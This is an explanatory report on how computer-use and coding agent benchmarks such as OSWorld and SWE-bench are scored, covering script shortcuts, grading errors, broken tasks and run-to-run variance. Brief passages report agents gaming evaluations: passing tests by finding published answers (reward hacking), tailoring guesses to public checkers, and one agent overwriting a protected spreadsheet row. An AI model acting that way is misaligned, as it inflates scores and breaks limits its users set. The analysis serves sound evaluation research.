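In coding tests, a model must find the code to change, much as a computer-use agent must find the right button, but it has much more to search. The repositories in the original SWE-bench average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the reference fix changes about 33 lines in one or two files. Jimenez and colleagues tested how much this search mattered for 2023 models. They first gave each model only the files that needed editing, then hid everything in those files except the code around the correct changes. Hiding the rest raised GPT-4's success rate from 1.3% to 3.4% and Claude 2's from 4.8% to 5.9%. Both models still failed nearly every task, so finding the code was only part of the difficulty.

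A patch in a coding test also has to work beyond the example in front of the agent, because it becomes part of a program that will run on many inputs. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 additional tests per task that check whether existing features still work. The agent therefore has to work out what else depends on the lines it is changing, which OSWorld's short tasks seldom require. In a typical spreadsheet task, the checker reads one finished file, and the agent's method doesn't have to work on any other.

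### Desktop tasks without the desktop

Epoch AI's 2025 review found that an agent could complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only a terminal. Some of these tasks were meant for the terminal, such as force-closing a frozen program from the command line. In others, the terminal is just a convenient alternative. For example, a person would probably install a VS Code extension through the menus, but a single command does the same thing.

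In a further 30% of the tasks, terminal commands and Python scripts could replace much of the intended GUI work. The two groups contain about 54 and 108 of the 361 tasks. One reviewer classified every task and another checked a sample, so these are informed estimates of how many tasks allow the shortcut. They don't measure how often agents take it.

An agent restricted to the mouse and keyboard can still run scripts by opening a terminal window and typing. Epoch AI shows Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python packages for handling tables during a spreadsheet task, even though the harness gave it no separate tool for running code.

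Some harnesses go further and direct the agent toward code. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) prompts its model to hand any task involving data manipulation, calculations or bulk operations to a second agent that writes programs. *GTA1* (2025) instructs its agent to change spreadsheet values with a function called `set_cell_values`. On many spreadsheet tasks, the scores of both computer-use agents depend heavily on skills that coding tests also measure.

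Terminal-based tests also cover some of the same kinds of work as computer-use tests. Terminal-Bench 3.0 grades spreadsheets, music scores and computer-aided designs, and OSWorld 2.0 has tasks in spreadsheet, music-notation and design programs. SWE-bench is not purely textual either, since about 2% of its original issues contain images, and the figure is 32% for the plotting library Matplotlib.

*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a terminal agent as one that makes most of its progress by running commands and reading text. Under this definition, the same model could be a terminal agent on one OSWorld task and a GUI agent on another.

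### Filling the blank cells, by mouse and by script

One of Epoch AI's examples shows how different the two routes can be. A spreadsheet is open in LibreOffice Calc, and the user wants each blank cell in B1:E30 filled with the value from the cell above it.

If cells B4 to B6 are blank, an agent using the mouse can click B3, copy it, drag across the blank cells and paste. Each gap takes four actions, so ten gaps would take about forty, plus any scrolling and a final save. The agent has to read small cells accurately and keep track of which gaps it has filled. If it copies B2 by mistake, the gap fills with the wrong value and no warning appears.

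People who know their software have a faster way to fill blank cells. For Excel, Microsoft Learn suggests selecting the range, opening the "Go To" dialog, choosing "Special" and then "Blanks," typing an equals sign, and pressing the up arrow and then Ctrl+Enter. This fills every blank cell at once with a formula that points to the cell above. Calc's menus are different, so an agent that has learned the Excel steps still has to find an equivalent.

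An agent using a script first has to find out which file is open, for example from the window's title. It can then run something like this:

```python
import openpyxl

path = "/home/user/report.xlsx"
book = openpyxl.load_workbook(path)
sheet = book.active

for row in range(2, 31):          # row 1 has nothing above it in the range
    for col in range(2, 6):       # columns B to E
        cell = sheet.cell(row, col)
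        if cell.value is None:
            cell.value = sheet.cell(row - 1, col).value

book.save(path)
```

The loop works from the top down, so it fills each run of blank cells with the last value above it. The amount of work doesn't depend on the number of gaps, and there is nothing to click.

However, the script can cause errors that using the mouse does not. It changes the file on disk while the Calc window still holds the old version. *HybridCUA* (2026), which trains agents to use both methods, warns them not to save from the window afterward, because that can overwrite the new file with the old contents. It also tells them to write plain values, since openpyxl does not calculate formulas. A formula written this way has no stored result for a checker to read, so the check may fail to find a value.

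*OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a variant of the benchmark that gives agents ready-made tools, offers an even shorter route. One tool, `fill_blank_down`, does the whole job in a single call. All three routes can produce the same spreadsheet and earn the same grade, but one requires visual precision, another requires programming, and the third requires only choosing the right tool.

### Two agents with nearly the same score

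The agents in OSWorld 2.0 also differ in how much of their work is programmatic. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its action budget on code, files or programming interfaces (which let programs exchange data). Claude Opus 4.7 used about 37% on these and about 37% on the GUI.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored almost the same when Opus 4.7 was limited to one action per step. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the 108 tasks, with a partial score of 49.5%. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9%, one more task than GPT-5.5, with a partial score of 49.1%.

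The two agents also tended to fail in different ways. In the purchase-order workflow, where a manager keeps changing the rules, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one approval.

The profiles come from one run per model, and the models differ in many other ways, so the profiles don't show that either style is better. The developers present the figures as descriptions rather than as an explanation of the scores.

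### What a gain can be credited to

Suppose a new model scores three points higher than its predecessor on OSWorld, a gain of about eleven tasks. Better scripting alone could account for the gain, because roughly 162 of the 361 tasks allow the agent to avoid much or all of the GUI work. Better clicking or better guesses about ambiguous instructions could also account for it. The score supports the claim that the new agent finished more of these tasks, but to credit the gain to GUI skill, a developer would have to show that it also appears on tasks with no easy script route, or that the trajectories contain fewer GUI mistakes.

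A higher score on SWE-bench Verified is very unlikely to reflect better mouse control. It could reflect better debugging, a better harness, or memorization, since the repositories are public. Brand and Denain found that nearly half of the tasks come from one repository, the web framework Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Even without that problem, a higher score would mainly be evidence of skill at small, well-described fixes in Python.

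Terminal-Bench covers more kinds of work, so a gain there is better evidence of general skill with commands and files. Some of that skill should carry over to the OSWorld tasks that a script can solve, but it would not help an agent click a moving button.

The size of the gap between two models also depends on the test. In the developer-reported figures from June, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.6 points on OSWorld-Verified. When both models ran in the same harness, they were 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on the harder version 3.0.

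## How often is the grade itself wrong?

Claude Fable 5's 1.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified amounts to about six tasks, so six wrong grades could create or erase it. A checker can reject a correct solution (a false negative) or pass work that doesn't meet the request (an undeserved success). Some tasks are also broken, meaning no agent can complete them as released.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

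In July 2026, Dong and colleagues published an audit of 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had graded as failures. They took 57 from released runs of three agents on OSWorld-Verified, and 23 or 24 from each of four web benchmarks. They spread the sample across agents and applications so that no single agent or application dominated.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots in every trajectory to decide whether the agent had really failed, the checker had rejected acceptable work, the task was broken, or the evidence was insufficient. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the trajectories without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. Where the two groups agreed,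 their judgment was final, and a majority vote settled the rest. For the other 46 trajectories, the audit used the models' shared verdict.

The audit found that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. The 95% interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, which is roughly the range of underlying rates that fits a sample of this size.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
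|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| **All** | **150** | **16** | **7** | **5** | **15.3%** |

In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the answer wrong. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. One OSWorld task is about the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery, so the folder where Linux would list one is empty.

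The samples for individual benchmarks are small. By the same method, the interval for OSWorld runs from about 10% to 29%. For WorkArena, finding no errors in 24 failures is still compatible with a true error rate as high as 14%.

These intervals also don't account for disagreement about what counts as acceptable work. On the 104 trajectories that all four judges reviewed, Claude Sonnet called 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups called 20.2% wrong. These were mostly difficult cases, so agreement would probably be better on an ordinary sample. Removing the screenshots also changed the results, with GPT-5.5 finding 8 false negatives instead of 14 and Claude finding 6 instead of 10.

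The audit examined only trajectories recorded as failures, so it could not detect undeserved successes, and its 17.5% for OSWorld is a share of failures, not of all tasks. An agent that scores 86% fails about 51 tasks. If 17.5% of those verdicts were wrong, its score would be missing about nine successes, or 2.5 points. The share of wrong verdicts is probably higher for strong agents, because they have fewer genuine failures but still fail the broken tasks.

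### Checking the successes too

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether one agent's successes and failures were graded correctly. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks with a 50-step budget, and it scored 55.9%. They reviewed every success by hand and found no task that had been wrongly marked as a success.

Two researchers then reviewed the failures. One found 37 false negatives and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Counting those 34 as successes would have raised the score by more than nine points, to about 65%. About 21% of the failure verdicts were therefore wrong, close to the 17.5% that Dong and colleagues found with different agents and a different procedure.

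In one of the rejected solutions, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands instead of through the menus. In another, it had to name a photo after the mountain in it and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg." The checker accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not that name. A third task asked for a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, and the checker looked only at column C. This last case is debatable, because most people would expect the new column next to the old ones.

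The absence of undeserved successes is reassuring, but it comes from one run of one agent, and a checker can have a loophole that this agent never used.

### Errors in the tasks themselves

Epoch AI also looked for such faults when it reviewed OSWorld task by task. Its two reviewers concluded that about 10% of the 361 tasks (roughly 36) have errors serious enough to make them invalid.

Some checkers are too strict. In one task, the agent must find rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month." The instruction includes no time of day, but the checker requires noon on both days, so an agent that finds the right cars for a 10 a.m. pickup fails.

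Other checkers are too lax. In one task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The spreadsheet opens at 260%, and the checker tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% also passes.

Some instructions have no clear meaning. One user wants to know which films from the "IMDB Top 30 list" they haven't seen, but the reviewers could not tell which list this meant. In another task, the instruction is clear but the reference answer is wrong. It gives a median price of 24.93, while the reviewers calculated 25.27, so an agent that gives the correct median fails.

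The 10% does not include the many instructions that are ambiguous but still allow a reasonable guess. For example, one task asks the agent to align a text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether this made the task unfair. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people completed 72% of the original benchmark. But people can also guess correctly on an ambiguous task, so the share could be higher.

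Epoch AI's figure of 10% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34 false negatives (9.4% of tasks) measure different things, although the percentages are close. Epoch AI's figure includes tasks with lax checkers, which make it easier to pass, while the false negatives include only grades that wrongly failed one agent.

### What the developers have repaired

The 10% remained after the July 2025 revision, which took a team of about ten people at XLANG Lab some two months. They loosened many checkers, corrected a faulty calculation in the e-book checker, and installed fonts whose absence had been changing the layout of documents. They also labeled tasks that depend on websites likely to change.

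Repairs have continued on a smaller scale. Exceeds AI, which publishes summaries of developers' code changes, lists a January 2026 fix to a spreadsheet task whose output had to go on a particular sheet, corrections to two more task files in March, and an April fix to an unreliable check of which folder was open in VS Code. These entries cover only a handful of tasks, so they don't show how many of the roughly 36 serious errors remain.

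### What happens when the instructions are clearer

An ambiguous instruction affects a comparison if one agent is better than another at guessing what the checker requires. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* by rewriting OSWorld's instructions. They gave GPT-5 each task's instruction, opening screenshot and checker code, and it added details that the checker required but the instruction left out, such as a file name or format. The rewritten instructions were supposed to sound like normal requests rather than lists of steps.

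They then ran three agents on the original and the clarified tasks, three times each. The table gives the average success rates.

| Agent | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | +2.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | +10.5 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | +4.7 points |

After the missing details were added to the task wording, Claude's lead over GPT-5 fell from 12.6 points to 5.0, while GPT-5's lead over Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, grew from 6.8 points to 12.6. The order of the three agents stayed the same.

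The most likely explanation is that Claude had been better than GPT-5 at guessing the intended result. This skill can be useful, since real users also give vague instructions. But it is different from operating the software, and a guess that matches the checker isn't always the one a user would prefer. In one task, the user asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive." Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the setting that dims the screen and failed, because the checker tested a different setting, the delay before the computer counts as idle.

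The experiment probably overstates the effect of ambiguity alone, because some of the rewritten instructions also made the work easier. In one task, the agent had to add Yann LeCun to a table using data from Google Scholar. The clarified version gives the URL of his profile and lists the six columns to fill in. Success rose from 0% to 100%, but the agent no longer had to find the profile.

Other rewrites adapted the request to a faulty checker. In one task, a user in Shenzhen clearly asks for the addresses of five self-service machines for travel permits, but the checker accepts a document only if it contains exactly three items. The clarified instruction asks for three addresses. No attempt had passed before this change, and all three passed after it.

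Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the worst side effects by reviewing tasks on which the success rate had changed sharply. They corrected 25 of the 361 instructions by hand, 20 because they had become impossible and 5 because they had become trivial. GPT-5 had made one instruction trivial by including the web address that the agent was supposed to find.

GPT-5 wrote the clarifications and was also one of the agents tested. Their wording may be especially easy for GPT-5 to follow, which could explain part of its larger gain. Repeating the test with clarifications written by another model would help settle this.

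### Nearly a third of a coding test

Coding tests have these problems too, even though they run the agent's code instead of searching for a setting or a file. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five experienced software engineers examined each one, and their judgments put the number of broken tasks at 249, or 34.1%. The estimate of 30% lies between the two. Both reviews covered only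 flagged tasks, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

Many of the problems resemble those in OSWorld. Some tests require details of the code that the instructions never mention, and others check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Some instructions omit a requirement that an agent could not reasonably infer, and others point the agent toward the wrong behavior.

OpenAI attributes these faults to how the tasks were created. The project's developers wrote the issues for one another, often as part of a long discussion, and wrote the tests to check one particular fix. A different fix can work equally well and still fail the tests. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

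The 30% shows that running unit tests doesn't guarantee a correct grade. It doesn't prove that coding tests are three times as faulty as OSWorld, because the two reviews used different standards for a serious error and OpenAI searched more intensively.

### When errors cancel and when they favor one agent

A wrong grade affects a comparison only if it treats the two agents differently. Suppose that agents A and B attempt the same *N* tasks. Let *F* be the number of an agent's correct solutions that the checker rejected, and *U* the number of its undeserved successes. Then, in percentage points,

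measured gap = real gap − 100 × (*F*ₐ − *F*ᵦ) / *N* + 100 × (*U*ₐ − *U*ᵦ) / *N*,

where the subscripts stand for agents A and B.

If both agents save the mountain photo as "Mount Huashan.jpg," both lose a success and the gap stays the same. A task that neither can pass, such as the one about the battery, also leaves the difference in solved tasks unchanged, but it slightly shrinks the gap in percentage points because it still counts toward the total. A lead of nine tasks is 2.5 percentage points out of 361 tasks, but it would be 2.8 if 36 broken tasks were removed.

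A checker that makes errors at the same rate for both agents makes them look more alike than they are. If it rejects 10% of correct solutions, the better agent has more correct solutions, so it loses more of them, and a real lead of 20 tasks appears as 18 on average. If the checker also passes 5% of incorrect solutions, the average lead falls to 17. In general, if the checker rejects a share *f* of correct solutions and passes a share *u* of incorrect ones, the expected lead is the real lead multiplied by (1 − *f* − *u*).

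Grading errors can also create a gap between agents that perform equally well. In an invented example, agents A and B each complete 315 of OSWorld's 361 tasks correctly. The checkers wrongly reject 5 of A's solutions and 14 of B's, because B more often solves a task in a way its author did not expect. A scores 85.9% and B scores 83.4%. This 2.5-point gap comes entirely from grading and is about as large as Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 5 in the official results.

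Such a difference is plausible because agents have different habits. A checker that misses a language change made from the command line will more often penalize an agent that prefers commands. This kind of fault would affect GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 unequally, because they relied on code to very different degrees in OSWorld 2.0.

The best measurements of grading errors for individual agents come from coding. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used stricter tests to recheck the passing solutions of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. The share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, and the differences were larger than chance would explain.

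Neighboring agents in the ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and correcting these errors reversed 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had any gap. However, when Dong, Zhan and Hu removed the same share of successes at random, about as many pairs changed places. The reversals therefore show only that neighbors were too close for their order to survive errors of this size, and aren't evidence that the old tests favored particular agents. The correction had a clearer effect at the top of the ranking. Before it, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, and afterward the leading group had five.

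This analysis treats the stricter tests as correct, although they may also reject some valid solutions. Dong, Zhan and Hu found no comparable set of error rates by agent for OSWorld. Without those rates, nobody can tell whether grading errors increase or reduce Fable 5's lead over Opus 5.

### The highest score that honest work can reach

Broken tasks also limit the top of the scale. If *I* of a benchmark's *N* tasks reject every honest solution, then an agent that does everything right will score

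100 × (*N* − *I*) / *N*.

If all of the roughly 36 tasks with serious errors in OSWorld were like this, the limit would be 90.0%. The top agent system in Yutori's copy of the official results scored 90.2%, which is 0.2 percentage points above that limit.

The actual limit is probably higher, because agents can still pass some invalid tasks. The lax zoom checker accepts good work along with bad, and an agent can satisfy the car rental checker by choosing noon. The developers have also repaired some tasks since the review.

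Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% does not reliably give the highest possible score. If no model could pass the broken 30% of SWE-bench Pro, no score would exceed 70%, but OpenAI reports that the best models reached 80.3%. Part of the difference comes from tests that check too little, which were the most common complaint in the engineers' review for 9.4% of the tasks. About 25% had other faults, which would put the limit at about 75%, so the best model must have passed at least 5% of the tasks despite a fault that should have counted against it. It may have inferred the missing requirement from the surrounding code or guessed well. An agent can also pass by finding a published answer instead of working one out, which Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes as a growing problem in coding tests.

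The exact maximum score that honest work can reach on OSWorld is unknown, so the table uses a few possible values to show how much it matters. Fable 5's score of 86.0% leaves about 51 failures. The last column assumes that these include every task that honest work cannot pass.

| Tasks that honest work cannot pass | Highest honest score | Share of Fable 5's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
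| 9 | 97.5% | 18% |
| 18 | 95.0% | 35% |
| 36 | 90.0% | 71% |

With 18 such tasks, an agent at 86% would be nine points below the highest score possible without lucky guesses, and more than a third of its failures would be unrelated to its ability. Two very capable agents would both complete nearly all the valid tasks, so more of any gap between them would come from the faulty ones, which an agent passes only if its guess matches the checker. A developer can improve those guesses without improving the agent's general skill, because OSWorld's tasks and checkers are public and anyone can look up that the rental car has to be ready at noon.

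## How much does a score change when the same agent is run again?

The same agent can fail a task in one run by looking for a 10 a.m. rental car, then pass it in the next by choosing noon. This raises its OSWorld score by 0.28 points, although the model, harness, task and checker are unchanged. Many tasks can switch between passing and failing like this, and the changes don't always cancel out.

### Why identical runs diverge

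A language model produces its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

Runs can differ even at temperature 0, a setting that should make them identical. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the last digits of a sum. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's probabilities come from billions of such operations, and their order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which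 one the model picks.

Evaluators who use a model over the internet have even less control. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the version of each coding agent and the name of each model. The hosting company still chose which build of the model answered, and the researchers had no record of its choice.

The computer the agent operates can also add variation, because its speed may differ slightly between runs. Suppose an agent clicks a menu and the harness then takes a screenshot. If the menu is already open, the model can choose an item. If the menu opens a moment later, the screenshot shows no change and the model may click again, which closes the menu.

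Small differences like these can grow because each step's input includes the agent's earlier output and what it has seen on the screen. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces this in a SWE-bench Verified task about Django's `Paginator`, a class that splits a long list into pages. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run went on to "search for" the class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

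Runs of the same agent usually start to differ early. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 with the recommended temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures, each averaged over tasks, summarize repeated runs. pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed.

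The results below are invented. An agent attempts five tasks four times each, and 1 stands for a pass.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Amazon's cookies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Duplicate two slides | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fill the blank cells | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Address the reminder email | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Report the battery percentage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
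| **Score of the run** | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** | **80%** | |

pass@1 is the average of the four scores, or 65%. An evaluator who ran the agent only once could have reported anything from 40% to 80%.

For *k* = 2, consider every pair of runs. The email task has six possible pairs. Both attempts fail in one pair (runs 2 and 3) and both succeed in another (runs 1 and 4), so the task contributes 5/6 to pass@2 and 1/6 to pass^2. In general, if an agent passes a task in *c* of *m* runs, the task contributes

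- 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*) to pass@k, and
- C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*) to pass^k,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is 0 if *b* is larger than *a*. Averaged over the five tasks, this gives

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 65.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| pass^k | 65.0% | 53.3% | 40.0% |

More attempts can raise pass@k but never lower it, and the reverse is true of pass^k. pass@k suits a user who can recognize a good result and discard the others, while pass^k is more relevant to someone who delegates the same job every week without checking it.

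### Ten runs on OSWorld

In April 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reported both measures for GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness. Over ten runs, the agent solved about 78% of OSWorld's tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. It never solved about 22% of the tasks, and it solved the remaining 42%, roughly 150 tasks, in some runs but not in others.

These figures also show that chance affects some tasks more than others. If the agent had a 60% chance of solving every task, it would solve nearly all of them at least once in ten runs and fewer than 1% of them every time. In fact, it almost always solves or almost always fails many of the tasks, and chance mostly affects the rest.

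A system that makes several attempts at each task can complete some tasks that a single attempt would fail, if it can identify a successful attempt. On the official leaderboard, Agent S3 with GPT-5 averages 62.6% with one attempt per task and scores 69.9% when it makes ten and chooses among them. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would presumably have brought the score close to 78%, so the system achieved about half of the possible gain.

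Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried to remove the randomness. They ran three smaller models at temperature 0 with batch-invariant inference, which keeps other requests on the server from affecting a model's calculations. Each cell in the table gives the average success rate over three runs, followed by the share of tasks solved in all three.

| Model | Normal sampling | Deterministic decoding |
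|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, in Agent S3 | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% |

Deterministic decoding helped two of the models but hurt Qwen, which reliably solved 20 fewer tasks. All three still passed some tasks in one run and failed them in another. A model with these settings should give the same answer to the same input, so the remaining differences probably came from the computer, for example from a screenshot taken slightly earlier or later. Making the agent follow a fixed written plan in every run didn't solve the problem either. It brought Qwen's share of reliably solved tasks back to 21.9%, but lowered UI-TARS-1.5's to 16.9%.

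In another experiment, they altered the desktop by resizing the mouse pointer, moving the dock (the bar of application icons) from the left edge to the bottom or the right, and changing the icons, the time zone and, in one version, the wallpaper. They compared three runs on the usual desktop with a set of one run on the usual desktop and two on altered ones. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a change that chance could explain. Kimi K2.5's share started lower, at 35.7%, and hardly changed.

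Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call all these changes cosmetic, although changing the time zone could alter the right answer to a task about "tomorrow." Real users' desktops differ by much more than a wallpaper and a dock, so a reliability figure from one fixed desktop is probably too high.

Some of the variation comes from the agent's choice of method. In the experiment described in the previous section, clearer instructions made GPT-5 more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all three runs from 45.4% to 57.6%. The share reached 65.1% when the agent also received a plan based on its earlier successes and failures, and a refined plan after another round. The same treatment did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose share went from 67.3% to 66.2%.

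### How flipping tasks move the score

Two runs can have the same score without solving the same tasks, because a task that goes from fail to pass can offset one that goes from pass to fail. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic improvements to harnesses, ran six models on OSWorld-Verified three times each with identical settings. Depending on the model, between 11.8% and 20.4% of the 361 tasks (about 43 to 74) received a zero in at least one run and a positive score in at least one other.

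This can be turned into an expected spread of the whole score. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average of many runs. If the agent solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the outcome of one task doesn't affect another, then the standard deviation in percentage points is

SD = (100 / *N*) × √(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

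A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to the sum, and a task it has a 50% chance of solving adds the most. Over three runs, the probability that the agent solves a task at least once and fails it at least once is 1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³, which simplifies to 3*p*(1 − *p*). The sum is therefore about a third of the number of tasks with mixed results. For the range that Yang and colleagues observed, this gives a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so an agent can be inconsistent on a fifth of the tasks while its overall score typically moves by little more than a point.

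### The zeros on the leaderboard

The few repeated runs on the official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, as Yutori copied it in August, mostly show spreads of about this size.

| Entry | Average score | Standard deviation | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 62.6% | 1.5 | 10 |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | 1.1 | 5 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% | 0.9 | 3 |
| Holo3 | 80.4% | 2.2 | 2 |
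| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 0.0 | 1 |

Claude Fable 5 has a standard deviation of 0.0 in the table because it was run only once. A standard deviation describes differences between runs, so this zero is not evidence that Fable 5 is more consistent than the other agents. The table also has no information about consistency for most other entries, since 55 of the 68 results for plain models come from a single run.

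Nobody has published the spread for this entry, but the formula above gives an upper limit. For a given average score, the spread is largest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. With an average of 86% on 361 tasks, that maximum is 1.8 points. The real spread is probably smaller, because a strong agent solves many of the tasks every time.

Holo3's standard deviation of 2.2 is a weak estimate because it comes from only two runs. Those runs were about 3.1 or 4.4 points apart, depending on which of two common formulas for standard deviation was used. If run scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a standard deviation of 1.5 from ten runs is compatible with a true value between about 1.0 and 2.7. A standard deviation of 2.2 from two runs is compatible with a true value of about 1 point or more, with no useful upper limit.

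Chance may also explain some odd results in the table, such as Claude Sonnet 4 scoring 43.9% with a limit of 50 steps and 41.4% with a limit of 100. Allowing more steps should rarely make an agent worse, and a difference of 2.5 points between two single runs is not unusual if each has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

Developers sometimes publish the average of several runs instead of the score from a single run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports an average of 83.4% over five runs on OSWorld-Verified. An average of five runs varies less than half as much as a single run, so this figure is steadier than the 83.4% that Claude Opus 5 has on the official leaderboard from one run.

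### Sixty thousand coding attempts

In the largest study of run-to-run variation, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, at both the recommended temperature and temperature 0. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, collecting 60,000 trajectories.

Each configuration's best and worst scores over ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B in a harness called R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its recommended temperature, with single runs from 21.4% to 26.4%. If a developer happened to get the lowest score before a small change to the model and the highest after it, the change would appear to add five points even if it had no effect.

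The range overstates the typical variation between runs because it compares only the highest and lowest scores. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the range of ten runs is usually about three times the standard deviation.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more repeatable. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, a slightly wider range than at the higher temperature. DeepSWE-preview, in a simple harness called nano-agent, had a standard deviation of 1.0 at both temperatures, but its average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0, a loss of about a third of its successes.

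The stronger agents were more dependable, though still far from perfect.

| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

All three models are well behind today's best models, so the exact spreads may not apply to them. The score of a model that solves nearly every task has less room to vary. But OSWorld has fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, so its score is about 18% more variable for the same mix of easy and uncertain tasks.

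Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides how much the results for one task can vary. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave coding agents a single task, to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored the finished programs on flights that the agents had never seen. The score was the chance that a program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Within a typical pairing, the standard deviation of the score was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. A single run of each pairing was therefore weak evidence of which was better.

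### One workflow, three scores

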